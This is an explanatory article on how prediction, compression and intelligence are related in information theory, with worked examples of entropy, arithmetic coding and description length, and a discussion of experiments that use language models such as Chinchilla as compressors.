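# Prediction, compression and intelligence: an idea from information theory and what language models show about it

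## The four claims and the terms they use

Prediction and compression are closely tied in information theory because the better a receiver can predict a message, the fewer symbols a sender needs to convey it. Suppose a reader has the words "She unlocked the door with her" and needs the last word. If the reader already expects "key", a single yes or no, which is one bit, may be enough to confirm it. A reader who knows no English, and to whom every letter is equally likely, needs the three letters spelled out at 4.7 bits each, or about 14 bits.

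A line of thought that runs from the mathematician Claude Shannon through Ray Solomonoff to Marcus Hutter extends this link to intelligence. It has become a live subject again because of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Their first and usually largest stage of training consists only of predicting the next piece of text, and they turned out to be able to do a great many other things. Discussions of the subject usually run four claims together:

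1. A good predictor of data is a good compressor of the same data, and the reverse. This is a theorem, with a condition on the reverse half.
2. The best possible predictor gives the most weight to the shortest program that explains the data. This is a theorem about an ideal that no computer can run.
3. Compressing well amounts to intelligence, or at least measures it. This is a thesis.
4. Training a machine to predict text should therefore yield general capability. This is a forecast.

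The "therefore" in the last one is where most of the trouble lies, because confirming any of these claims does not confirm the next.

### How the claims arose

The claims accumulated over about sixty years. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defined a measure of information and proved how far a code can shorten messages from a source with known statistics. His *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used this measure to estimate how compressible English is from people's guesses about how a text continues. People can complete an unfinished phrase because they know the statistics of their language without having studied them. Ray Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) brought in computer programs, treating a sequence of symbols as more probable in advance if a shorter program makes a universal computer print it. Jorma Rissanen's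 *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) turned a related idea into a statistical method, choosing the model that lets one write down the observed data in the fewest digits. Matthew Mahoney's *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) proposed compression of a standard text as an alternative to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a judge who questions it cannot tell it from a human. Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) built a theory of an ideal agent on Solomonoff's predictor, and in 2006 the Hutter Prize began to offer money for better compression of an extract from Wikipedia. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a large language model trained only to predict text from web pages, and argued that such a model picks up other tasks along the way. The systems of 2026 still start with that kind of training, followed by a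 good deal of further training. The mathematics is also still developing. In October 2026, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, by Noam Mazor, Morgan and Pass, offered new proofs about when a compressor can serve as a predictor.

### Surprise, entropy and log loss

In information theory, an outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, or equivalently −log₂ p. An outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so taking the logarithm makes their surprises add.

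Suppose the sentence about the door has four possible endings and the reader's probabilities are correct, meaning that over many such sentences each ending occurs as often as the reader expects.

| Ending | Probability | Surprise in bits | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| card | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| phone | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| thumb | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

Shannon worked through the same case with the letters A, B, C and D. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one stops. The length of each codeword in bits equals the surprise of the ending it represents. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

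That average surprise is the Shannon entropy of the source, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Shannon proved that no lossless code, which lets the receiver restore the message exactly, has a shorter average length. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, which gives 2 bits for four endings. The codeword lengths match the surprises exactly here only because the probabilities are halves, quarters and eighths. Other probabilities make some rounding unavoidable, but arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole message at once, makes the loss negligible for long messages.

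Real predictors assign probabilities that are somewhat wrong, which raises the average number of bits they need. A reader who gives each of the four endings 1/4 needs 2 bits for every ending, when the average could have been 1.75. A reader who ranks the endings in reverse, with 1/8 for "key", 1/8 for "card", 1/4 for "phone" and 1/2 for "thumb", needs an average of 1/2 × 3 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 = 2.625 bits, which is more than the reader who treats all four as equally likely.

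The name for this average is log loss, or cross-entropy. The true frequencies determine how often each ending comes up, and the model's probabilities determine how many bits it costs when it does. The excess over the entropy (0.25 bits for the reader without an opinion, 0.875 for the one who is upside down) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the source from the model. It is never negative, and

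log loss = entropy + KL divergence.

In the invented example, we can compute both the entropy and the KL divergence. For English, nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers measure the log loss, which is a model's average surprise at the text that came next. If one model has a lower log loss than another on the same large body of text, its KL divergence is also lower, because the entropy of the source is the same for both. Log loss alone doesn't show how much of the remaining loss is the model's error and how much is the real unpredictability of English.

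Log loss is also a stricter score than counting correct guesses. If one model gives the right word, "key", a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, and both rank every other ending lower, then both guess correctly. But the surprise is 0.15 bits for the first model and 1.32 bits for the second. Log loss penalizes overconfidence even more heavily, and a model that gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite log loss. From here on, "good predictor" means one with a low log loss.

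### Language models and pretraining

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. To produce text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Simple language models are much older than the computers that now run them. Shannon produced text by hand using what was in effect a model of which words follow which in English. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, then opened it at another page, read until he found that word, wrote down the word after it, and repeated the process with the new word. One sample contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought not at all unreasonable as English. This method takes only the previous word into account, and Shannon remarked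 that the labour becomes enormous at the next stage, which uses the previous two. For longer sequences, a book would also contain too little text, because most sequences of five or six words don't occur even once in a given book.

A modern language model replaces the book with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of setting these weights. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text from a very large collection, checks the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the surprise. It repeats this for what may be trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the text or marks answers as right, because the text already contains the next token.

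A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if the passage looks like the start of an exam paper. The chatbots people use have also gone through post-training, which is later training on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. Anyone judging what prediction alone can do has to distinguish base models from post-trained ones.

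Surprises add, so a model's log loss on a passage can be calculated from the probability it gave each token. If a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the passage has probability 1/64 and a surprise of 6 bits, or 2 bits per token. Another model might divide the same passage into six tokens and give each a probability of 1/2. Its total is also 6 bits, but that is only 1 bit per token, so it would look twice as good just because it divides the text differently. Researchers therefore often divide by the number of characters instead. If the passage is 12 characters long, both models have a loss of 0.5 bits per character.

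### What kind of claim each one is

The link between prediction and compression is mathematically proven, at least in the direction from predictor to compressor. If sender and receiver have the same language model, the sender can encode any text in at most two bits more than its total surprise under that model, a bound that Mazor and colleagues state and use. A page with a surprise of 5,000 bits therefore takes at most 5,002. On average over the source, the length is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus two bits. Grégoire Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling is Compression* that the usual training of language models, which minimises log loss, already trains them for maximum compression.

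In the reverse direction, every lossless code implies a set of probabilities, with a codeword of L bits corresponding to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. But computing the prediction for the next token from these probabilities can be infeasible. Mazor and colleagues prove that prediction and compression are equivalent, to within two bits, when the code keeps messages in their alphabetical order. Without that condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.

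None of this concerns intelligence or meaning. The theorem applies to an ordinary file compressor such as gzip as much as to a language model. Shannon set meaning aside on the first page: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The theorem also doesn't help us find a good predictor.

In principle, the claim about short programs answers that last problem. Shannon had already noticed an example. A machine that calculates the digits of π produces a sequence with no chance in it, so its entropy is zero, and a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits. To anyone who goes only by how often each digit occurs, the digits look random and take log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits each to encode. The first million digits would then take 3.32 million bits, although a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could produce them. The ideal predictor,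 which goes back to Solomonoff, is a mixture of all programmable predictors, in which each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's weight. Delétang and colleagues explain that the mixture's total surprise on any sequence exceeds that of any one programmable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

This is also a theorem, although Solomonoff acknowledged in 1964 that his paper contained few rigorous results, and the main proofs came later. Its weakness is that no computer can carry out the calculation, because it ranges over all possible programs, so the proof about the ideal predictor doesn't apply to any existing machine. Whether a trained neural network comes close to that ideal is an empirical question.

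The claim about intelligence can't be proved mathematically, because "intelligence" has no agreed definition from which to prove anything. The Hutter Prize website, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, begins its answer to "What is (artificial) intelligence?" by saying that intelligence takes many forms, among them creativity, learning, deduction and building analogies. The boldest wording comes from *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, an internet newsgroup post in which James Bowery (2006) shared an excerpt from Mahoney's rationale for the prize. According to the excerpt, Hutter proved that finding the optimal behaviour of a rational agent is equivalent to compressing its observations. But such a proof is about an idealised agent, and it applies to intelligence only if one accepts that agent as the definition of intelligence. Mazor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to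 the idea, call the link between intelligence and compression a long-standing hypothesis.

A weaker version of the claim is that compression only measures intelligence, as a vocabulary test may measure general ability even though nobody believes that ability consists of knowing words. Mahoney argued for something like this in 1999. He wrote that answering "What are roses?" in Turing's game seems to require the same knowledge of the world as predicting the next word after "Roses are". The argument is plausible but unproven. Unlike a definition, it can be tested by checking whether systems that compress better also do better at other things. A good correlation would support compression as a measure of intelligence but do little to settle whether the two are the same.

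The forecast about training is different again, because testing it requires training a model and seeing what it can do. Early statements of the forecast were about perfect prediction or compression. The *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, a page on Mahoney's website, claims that solving the prediction problem for text implies passing the Turing test. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) likewise argues that ideal text compression, if it were possible, would be equivalent to passing the test. Nobody has an ideal compressor of English, so the forecast that matters in practice is about imperfect predictors. It requires general abilities to appear at a log loss that training can reach.

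That does not follow from the earlier claims. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains the line "17 × 24 = 408" once. A model that cannot multiply, and spreads its probability over all three-digit numbers, has a surprise of about 10 bits at the answer. Averaged over the whole text, this adds 0.001 bits per token. The model therefore compresses the text almost as well as one that can multiply, but it lacks an ability that a generally capable system should have. Whether further training removes such small errors, and whether it does so by teaching the model to multiply or to memorise common products, depends on the neural network and its data and cannot be derived from a coding theorem. The forecast could also come true even if the thesis about intelligence is false, for instance because so many useful tasks occur in written text that a model trained to predict it gets practice at them.

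## Why a predictor is a compressor, and when a compressor is a predictor

By Shannon's source coding theorem, no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy, but some code can get as close to that limit as anyone likes by encoding long enough messages at once.

The lower limit on average code length follows from the lower limit on log loss. If we produce random bits by tossing a coin, the chance that they begin with a particular codeword of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ. In any code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the bits can begin with at most one codeword, so these chances add up to at most 1 and can serve as a model's probabilities. Under that model, the surprise of each message is the length of its codeword. The code's average length is therefore the model's log loss, which is never below the entropy.

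To show that codes can approach the limit, Shannon listed all messages of N symbols from the most to the least probable. For each message, he added up the probabilities of the messages above it, wrote the total as a binary fraction, and kept as many digits after the point as the message has bits of surprise, rounded up. For the four endings of the sentence about the door, the totals are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and the surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. This gives 0, 10, 110 and 111, the same codewords as in the earlier table. Rounding up adds less than one bit per message, or less than 1/N of a bit per symbol, which becomes negligible as the messages get longer.

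This method requires a sorted list of all possible messages, but with 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters, too many to sort. Giving each symbol its own codeword avoids the list but requires rounding to whole bits at every symbol. A token with probability 0.99 has a surprise of 0.0145 bits, but its codeword takes at least one bit, about 70 times as much. A good language model often assigns probabilities that high, so rounding would erase most of its advantage. Arithmetic coding needs no list and rounds only once, at the end of the message.

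### Arithmetic coding step by step

Amir Said's *Introduction to Arithmetic Coding* (2004) describes the method as creating a sequence of nested intervals. Suppose the alphabet has only the letters A, E, S and T, and the sender wants to transmit the word SEAT. The sender and receiver share a model that gives the probability of each possible next letter, given the letters so far.

The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in alphabetical order. Each letter gets a share as wide as its probability. If the model gives A 1/8, E 1/8, S 1/2 and T 1/4, then S gets the part from 0.25 to 0.75. The sender keeps only that part and looks up the model's probabilities for the letter after S. Suppose they are 1/4 for A, 1/4 for E, 1/8 for S and 3/8 for T. The sender divides the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 in these proportions, and E gets the part from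 0.375 to 0.5. After SE, the model gives A 1/2, E 1/4, S 1/8 and T 1/8. After SEA, it gives A 1/8, E 1/8, S 5/8 and T 1/8.

| Letter sent | Its probability | Interval kept | Width | Binary digits fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1/2 | none |
| E | 1/4 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 1/8 | 011 |
| A | 1/2 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 1/16 | 0110 |
| T | 1/8 | 0.4296875 to 0.4375 | 1/128 | 0110111 |

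Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end. Any number in the last interval identifies SEAT, and the sender picks one that is short in binary. Here the lower end, 0.4296875, is 0.0110111 in binary, so the 7-bit message is 0110111. The sender can start transmitting before encoding the whole word. Every number in the interval from 0.375 to 0.5 begins with 0.011 in binary, so the sender can transmit 011 right after encoding the E. The sender can't transmit anything after encoding only the S, because the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 contains some numbers that begin with 0.0 in binary and others that begin with 0.1.

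The receiver repeats the same divisions. The number 0.4296875 lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the first letter is S. The receiver then looks up the model's probabilities after S, divides the interval as the sender did, and finds the number in E's share. Repeating this process gives A and then T. To divide each interval, the receiver needs only the model and the letters it has already decoded, so a program that predicts one token at a time is enough. The two copies of the model must agree exactly. If they differ slightly in one probability, a boundary moves and the number may land in the wrong share, in which case the rest of the message is likely to be nonsense.

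The receiver can't tell from the number alone when to stop decoding. In Said's example, the decoder is allowed to continue past the end of a six-symbol message, and it produces two more symbols that nobody sent. The usual remedy is a special end-of-text token, to which the model assigns a probability as it does to any other token.

The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities of the letters, 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128, so the surprise of the word is log₂ 128 = 7 bits. SEAT needs only seven digits because its interval is exactly the set of numbers that begin with 0110111. Another interval of the same width might straddle two such sets, but one more digit is always enough, because any interval 1/128 wide contains all the numbers that share some eight-digit beginning. If the probability of the message is not a power of 1/2, rounding the surprise up to a whole number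 adds less than one bit. The code is therefore never longer than the surprise plus two bits.

All the numbers that begin with the sent digits must lie inside the interval, because more bits may follow, for instance from the next message. In Said's example, the final interval runs from 0.7426 to 0.7428, which corresponds to a surprise of about 12.3 bits, but he finds a number inside it with only 11 binary digits, 0.10111110001. That works if the receiver knows where the digits end. If other digits might follow, the sender has to add two zeros, for 13 digits in total, so that the number stays inside the interval whatever comes next.

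Real computers store the ends of the intervals with limited precision. Delétang and colleagues note that with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, this adds a negligible number of bits to the compressed output.

### Training on log loss shortens the code

The surprises of the four letters in SEAT add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits, and this sum is also the loss that pretraining reduces. If a training step raises the probability of T after SEA from 1/8 to 1/4, the loss on the word falls from 7 bits to 6, and the final interval widens to 1/64, so the code is one binary digit shorter. Training doesn't need to run an arithmetic coder, because the loss already gives the size of the file the coder would produce.

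A model with a log loss of 2 bits per token compresses a text of a million tokens to 2 million bits (250,000 bytes), plus at most two bits of overhead for the whole text. Many training programs report the loss in natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The compressed size doesn't include the model, which the receiver must already have and which may be far larger than the text.

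Mazor and colleagues note that part of the two-bit overhead is unavoidable. A source that sends the same message nearly every time has an entropy close to zero, but the codeword for that message is still at least one bit long. So no method can guarantee an average overhead below one bit for every source.

The coder is the same whatever model supplies the probabilities, so any difference in compression comes from the model. Said's example is a simple model of English based only on how often each character occurs. A space, with a probability of about 0.15, takes 2.7 bits, and "z", with a probability of 0.0005, takes 11. The average is about 4 bits per character, half of the 8 bits a computer normally uses. A model that also uses the preceding text can compress much better with the same coder.

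### Turning code lengths into predictions

In the reverse direction, the coin-tossing argument turns any code into a model of whole messages, in which a message with an L-bit codeword has probability 2⁻ᴸ. A language model has to be more specific and give the probability of each possible next token after an unfinished text.

Delétang and colleagues estimate the probability of each possible next byte from differences in compressed length. They compress the text so far, then compress it again with each possible next byte added, and give each byte a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of extra bits. If the text so far compresses to 800 bits, and to 803 with an "e" added or 811 with a "q", then "e" has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and "q" has a weight of 2⁻¹¹, or 1/2,048. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the probabilities. To generate text, one draws a byte according to these probabilities,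 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

They tried this with gzip, a common file compressor, and compared the results with output from Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. For text, they supplied 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords, ending with "he or", and generated the next 100 bytes. One gzip sample begins "Suasa8g thformp0iufoof". The largest version of Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, continued with "she may use either title, but the hereditary peerage is considered to be superior". For images, they supplied the left half of each row of a photograph, 250 of 500 pixels, and generated the right half, treating each row separately. gzip's results were mostly noise. Chinchilla's were smoother and in places suited the picture, but they got worse towards the right-hand edge, and the researchers call both sets of samples incoherent.

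Part of the explanation is that gzip compresses text much less well than Chinchilla, so it would have been the weaker predictor under any conversion. The conversion method also has faults, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of gzip's weakness. gzip saves space by replacing strings that have occurred before with short references to them. After "the House of L", the continuation that takes few bits is the whole string "ords", and a test that adds one byte at a time can miss the saving. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that looking several steps ahead would improve the samples. The length of a gzip file is also a whole number of bytes, so adding a letter often changes it by either 0 or 8 bits. The rule then treats two letters as either equally likely or differing in probability by a factor of 256.

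Even a compressor that measures lengths to the bit has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Mazor and colleagues take a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Lengths in whole bits can only give the two symbols weights whose ratio is a power of two. The best available choice is 2/3 and 1/3, which adds about 0.014 bits per symbol to the log loss, or about 1,400 bits over 100,000 symbols. An arithmetic coder with the right probabilities would waste at most two bits over the same text.

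A model can predict text well and still generate it badly. Delétang and colleagues say that theory gives no strong guarantee that good compression leads to good samples, although lower log loss has often gone with better text in practice. For example, a hypothetical model could toss a coin before each text and produce perfect English on heads and random characters on tails. It would give every English text at least half the probability that a perfect model would, so its log loss would be at most one bit higher for the entire text. It would therefore compress English almost perfectly, even though half the texts it generated would be gibberish.

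### Compressors that keep their inputs in order

Turning a compressor into a predictor is difficult because a code assigns lengths to complete texts, while a prediction concerns every way an unfinished text might continue. To find the probability of T after SEA, one should add up 2⁻ᴸ over every complete text that begins with SEAT, do the same for SEA, and divide the first sum by the second. These sums can have as many terms as Shannon's list has messages. The rule used with gzip replaces each sum with a single compressed length.

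Mazor and colleagues prove that the sums become easy for a monotone compressor, one that puts codewords in the same dictionary order as the texts they encode. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out the intervals in alphabetical order. In the example above, SEAS comes before SEAT, and its codeword, 011001, comes before SEAT's, 0110111. Gzip isn't guaranteed to preserve this order.

The theorem concerns how far a predictor's average loss or a compressor's average code length exceeds the entropy, in bits per complete text. Given an efficient next-token predictor within δ bits of the entropy, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits. Given an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ bits, one can build an efficient predictor that is also within δ bits. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length.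 The compressor is built with arithmetic coding, as before. The construction of the predictor is new and begins by feeding random bits to the decompressor.

To turn a code into a random text generator, we can toss a fair coin many times, read the results from the left until they form a codeword, and decode it. A text whose codeword has L bits comes up whenever the tosses begin with those bits, so its probability is at least 2⁻ᴸ and its surprise is at most L bits. (If the tosses don't begin with any codeword, the generator returns the last text whose codeword comes before them in order, which can only raise that text's probability.) The generator's average loss is therefore no greater than the code's average length.

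The remaining step, calculating its next-token probabilities, relies on the order. All the texts that begin with SEA stand next to each other in the dictionary. Because the compressor preserves order, the random strings that decode to those texts are also next to each other when listed as binary numbers. We can therefore count them by finding the first and the last, which binary search does quickly. Each step of the search decodes the string in the middle of the remaining list, checks where the result falls relative to the texts that begin with SEA, and discards the half that can't contain the boundary. With strings of 1,000 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, but about 1,000 steps are enough to find each end.

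The small example can be counted by hand. Of the 128 strings of seven binary digits, the eight from 0110000 to 0110111 decode to words that begin with SEA, and only 0110111 decodes to SEAT. The probability of T after SEA is therefore 1 in 8, the same as in the model that produced the code. With a compressor that doesn't preserve order, the eight strings could be anywhere among the 128. For strings of realistic length, finding all the matches might take too long to be practical.

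### A perfect compressor that doesn't help with prediction

Mazor and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method works in general without the order. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example of a one-way function, because it is easy to do and apparently hard to undo. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

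If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a source picks a random seed of 1,000 bits, stretches it to 2,000 bits, and sends those 2,000 bits followed by the seed itself. A compressor for this source can keep only the last 1,000 bits, and the decompressor can run the generator on them to recover the rest. Both programs are fast, and no compressor can do better, because the code length equals the entropy of the source.

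A next-bit predictor has to start at the beginning of the message, where the bits look like coin tosses. If it could predict them appreciably better than chance, it would be a test that distinguishes them from coin tosses, and by assumption no such test exists. Its loss is therefore about 2,000 bits before it reaches the seed, although the entropy of the whole message is only 1,000 bits. These figures are only illustrative, because the proof concerns what happens as the seed gets longer. The excess loss grows in proportion to the length of the seed, so no constant like the two bits of arithmetic coding can cover it.

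The problem is the order in which the predictor receives the bits. If the source sent the seed first, an efficient predictor would incur a loss of 1,000 bits on the seed, run the generator, and predict the remaining 2,000 bits with certainty. The reordered messages would contain the same information and so have the same entropy.

Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a weaker version that need only be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, then order doesn't matter, and any efficient compressor leads to an efficient predictor that is about as good, apart from a small statistical error. Few cryptographers expect that one-way functions don't exist.

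The paper presents the need for order as an explanation of why people have had more success building compressors from language models than language models from compressors. The proof doesn't establish that this explains the gzip experiment. The source with the seed at the end is artificial, designed to make prediction hard, and nobody has shown that the regularities in English are hidden in a similar way. Gzip's weak compression and the one-byte test explain its poor samples more simply. If one-way functions exist, the theorem does rule out a general method for turning every good compressor into a good predictor in reasonable time.

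Any language model can therefore be used as a compressor. The reverse is true in principle, because every code implies next-token probabilities, but calculating them may take too long to be possible in practice. It is practical for compressors that preserve order and for those that already contain a predictor, including traditional ones such as PPM and PAQ8, whose predictions can be read directly. This limit matters little to research that measures language models by how well they compress, since those models are already predictors. But a small compressed file is not by itself evidence of an ability to predict, since the compressor that keeps only the seed produces the smallest possible files for its source and doesn't help to guess the next bit.

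## Counting the size of the model

A decompressor that contains a copy of Wikipedia can restore Wikipedia from a single bit that means "print it". This doesn't count as compression, because the text has only moved from the file into the program. Language models raise a milder form of the same problem, because the receiver needs the model as well as the compressed file.

Researchers therefore distinguish two compression rates. The raw rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, so lower is better. The adjusted rate adds the size of the model to the compressed size before dividing. If a 2 GB model compresses a 1 GB file to 0.1 GB, the raw rate is 10% and the adjusted rate is 210%, so sending the model and the compressed file would take more than twice as much data as sending the original file.

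### Chinchilla's two compression rates

Delétang and colleagues measured both rates in 2023 on three collections of 1 GB each. The first was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The second held small greyscale patches cut from photographs, and the third held audiobook recordings. The language models could take in only a short stretch of data at a time, so the researchers cut everything into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each chunk separately. They tested DeepMind's Chinchilla models and much smaller models that they had trained from scratch on enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9. All of these are Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models.

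| Compressor | Text, raw | Images, raw | Speech, raw | Text, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, whole file | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| gzip, in chunks | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% | 48.1% |
| Small Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 62.2% | 24.9% | 211.3% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

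The largest Chinchilla has the best raw rate in every column and by far the worst adjusted rate. Its 70 billion weights take two bytes each, or 140 GB in total, which is 140 times the size of the file. Compressing the weights hardly helps. Gzip and LZMA2, the method 7-Zip uses, only reduced a smaller Transformer's weights to about 90% of their original size.

The model's 140 GB would matter less on a larger body of text. If Chinchilla kept its raw rate of 8.3%, it would save 0.917 GB on every gigabyte, so the savings would equal the model's size after about 150 GB of text. After about 950 GB, the model and the compressed text together would be smaller than LZMA2's output, which is 23.0% of the original size. Both figures assume that Chinchilla would compress other text as well as it compresses Wikipedia, which is doubtful because its training data included Wikipedia about 3.4 times over.

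The results for images and speech are more surprising, because Chinchilla was trained on text. It still beat the image format PNG, which reached 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC, which reached 30.3%. Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the regularities of a chunk as it reads it, without changing its weights. The small Transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, didn't manage this, and their confident wrong predictions made the images and speech larger. The one with 3.2 million weights more than doubled the size of both.

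The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla than its table does (43.4% instead of 48.0% for images, and 16.4% instead of 21.0% for speech), and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both gaps are 4.6 percentage points, which suggests a fixed overhead that only the table includes. The overhead may come from the bit that the researchers removed from each byte, so that the models could read the data as text, and stored separately, but this can't be the whole explanation because a full bit for every byte would add 12.5 points. Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC with either set of figures.

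Leaving out the model's size is fair if the receiver of the file already has the model. *Waiting to Decompress*, a 2026 study by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues of what such compression costs, often makes this assumption for general-purpose language models, but would count the weights of a model trained on one particular dataset. This is reasonable for storage, where one model can serve millions of files, although storage isn't yet a practical use. The study estimates that compressing data with a language model would take 10 years to pay for itself compared with storing it uncompressed, and 120 years compared with using traditional compressors. But the model's size should be counted when the question is whether the model has found regularities in its data or has only stored the data, because any stored data would be in the weights.

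### How large a model the data can pay for

The model size with the best adjusted rate depends on the amount of data. Delétang and colleagues found that enlarging a model first improved its adjusted rate and then worsened it, and that the turning point came at a larger model size for larger datasets. The table below shows why, using their three small Transformers. The figures for 1 GB are theirs. The others are estimates for shorter texts, calculated as if each model's raw rate stayed the same and only the share taken up by the weights changed.

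| Amount of text | 200,000 weights | 800,000 weights | 3.2 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 34.9% | 37.7% | 81.0% |
| 100 MB | 31.3% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| 1 GB | 30.9% | 21.9% | 17.7% |

For 10 MB of text, the smallest model is best, because the 6.4 MB of weights in the largest would take up most of the compressed file. At 100 MB, the middle model is slightly better than the others, and at 1 GB the largest is best. Adding a weight makes the compressed file smaller only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to store the weight.

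This is the principle of minimum description length, which goes back to Rissanen's 1978 paper. It says to choose the model that minimises

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with the model's help.

A description in this form is a two-part code. The first part penalises complexity, because a more complicated model has to save at least as many bits in describing the data as it adds to the first part. The principle is a version of Occam's razor, the rule to prefer simple explanations, with both simplicity and fit measured in bits.

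Neural networks do badly by this standard if one writes down their weights directly. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) tests several codes on two standard collections of labelled images. Sender and receiver both have the images, so the sender transmits only the labels. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits. With ten equally likely labels, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, for a total of 199,000 bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, so its labels take 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels it is supposed to compress. Published methods for shrinking trained networks reduced the size of the weights, but they still took more than twice as many bits as the MNIST labels and more than 80 times as many as the CIFAR-10 labels.

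One method did produce a very short description. Instead of adjusting every weight separately, the training program adjusts a few hundred numbers, each of which moves all the weights in a random direction. The receiver can recreate the directions from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only the numbers. For MNIST, 290 numbers were enough for 90% accuracy, and at 32 bits each they take 9,280 bits. The same network trained in the ordinary way has far more than 290 weights to list, but a long list doesn't prove that the network has no short description.

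### Learning while encoding

A prequential code transmits the data without sending the model's weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training program. The sender encodes the first piece of data with the untrained model, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their models on that piece, which leaves them with identical weights. The sender encodes the next piece with the improved model, and the process repeats. By the end, the receiver has the data and can reconstruct the trained model.

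Suppose a text contains only the letters A and B, and a simple model gives A the probability (As so far + 1) / (letters so far + 2). If the text begins with seven As, the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 7/8. The product is 1/8, so the seven letters take 3 bits to encode, compared with 7 bits for a model that never learns. After the seventh letter, the model gives A a probability of 8/9. If the receiver had started with a model fixed at 8/9, the same letters would have taken 1.2 bits. The other 1.8 bits are needed because the model has to learn from the text that it consists mostly of As.

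The prequential code length is the sum of −log₂ p(xᵢ) over all the pieces of data, where p comes from the model trained on the pieces before xᵢ. The total must also include the length of the training program, including the structure of the network and the random seed, but this program is small and doesn't grow with the number of weights. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the prequential code length plus the program's length is an upper bound on the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data.

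Blier and Ollivier found that this code was much shorter than the alternatives.

| Code for the labels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 8.6 million bits | over 428 million bits |
| Variational code | 22,200 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential code | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

The variational code saves space by transmitting each weight only as precisely as the data justify. It was the traditional way to estimate description lengths for neural networks, and its poor result was surprising because the method explicitly minimises a code length. The networks with the best prequential codes also classified 99.5% of new images correctly on MNIST and 93.3% on CIFAR-10.

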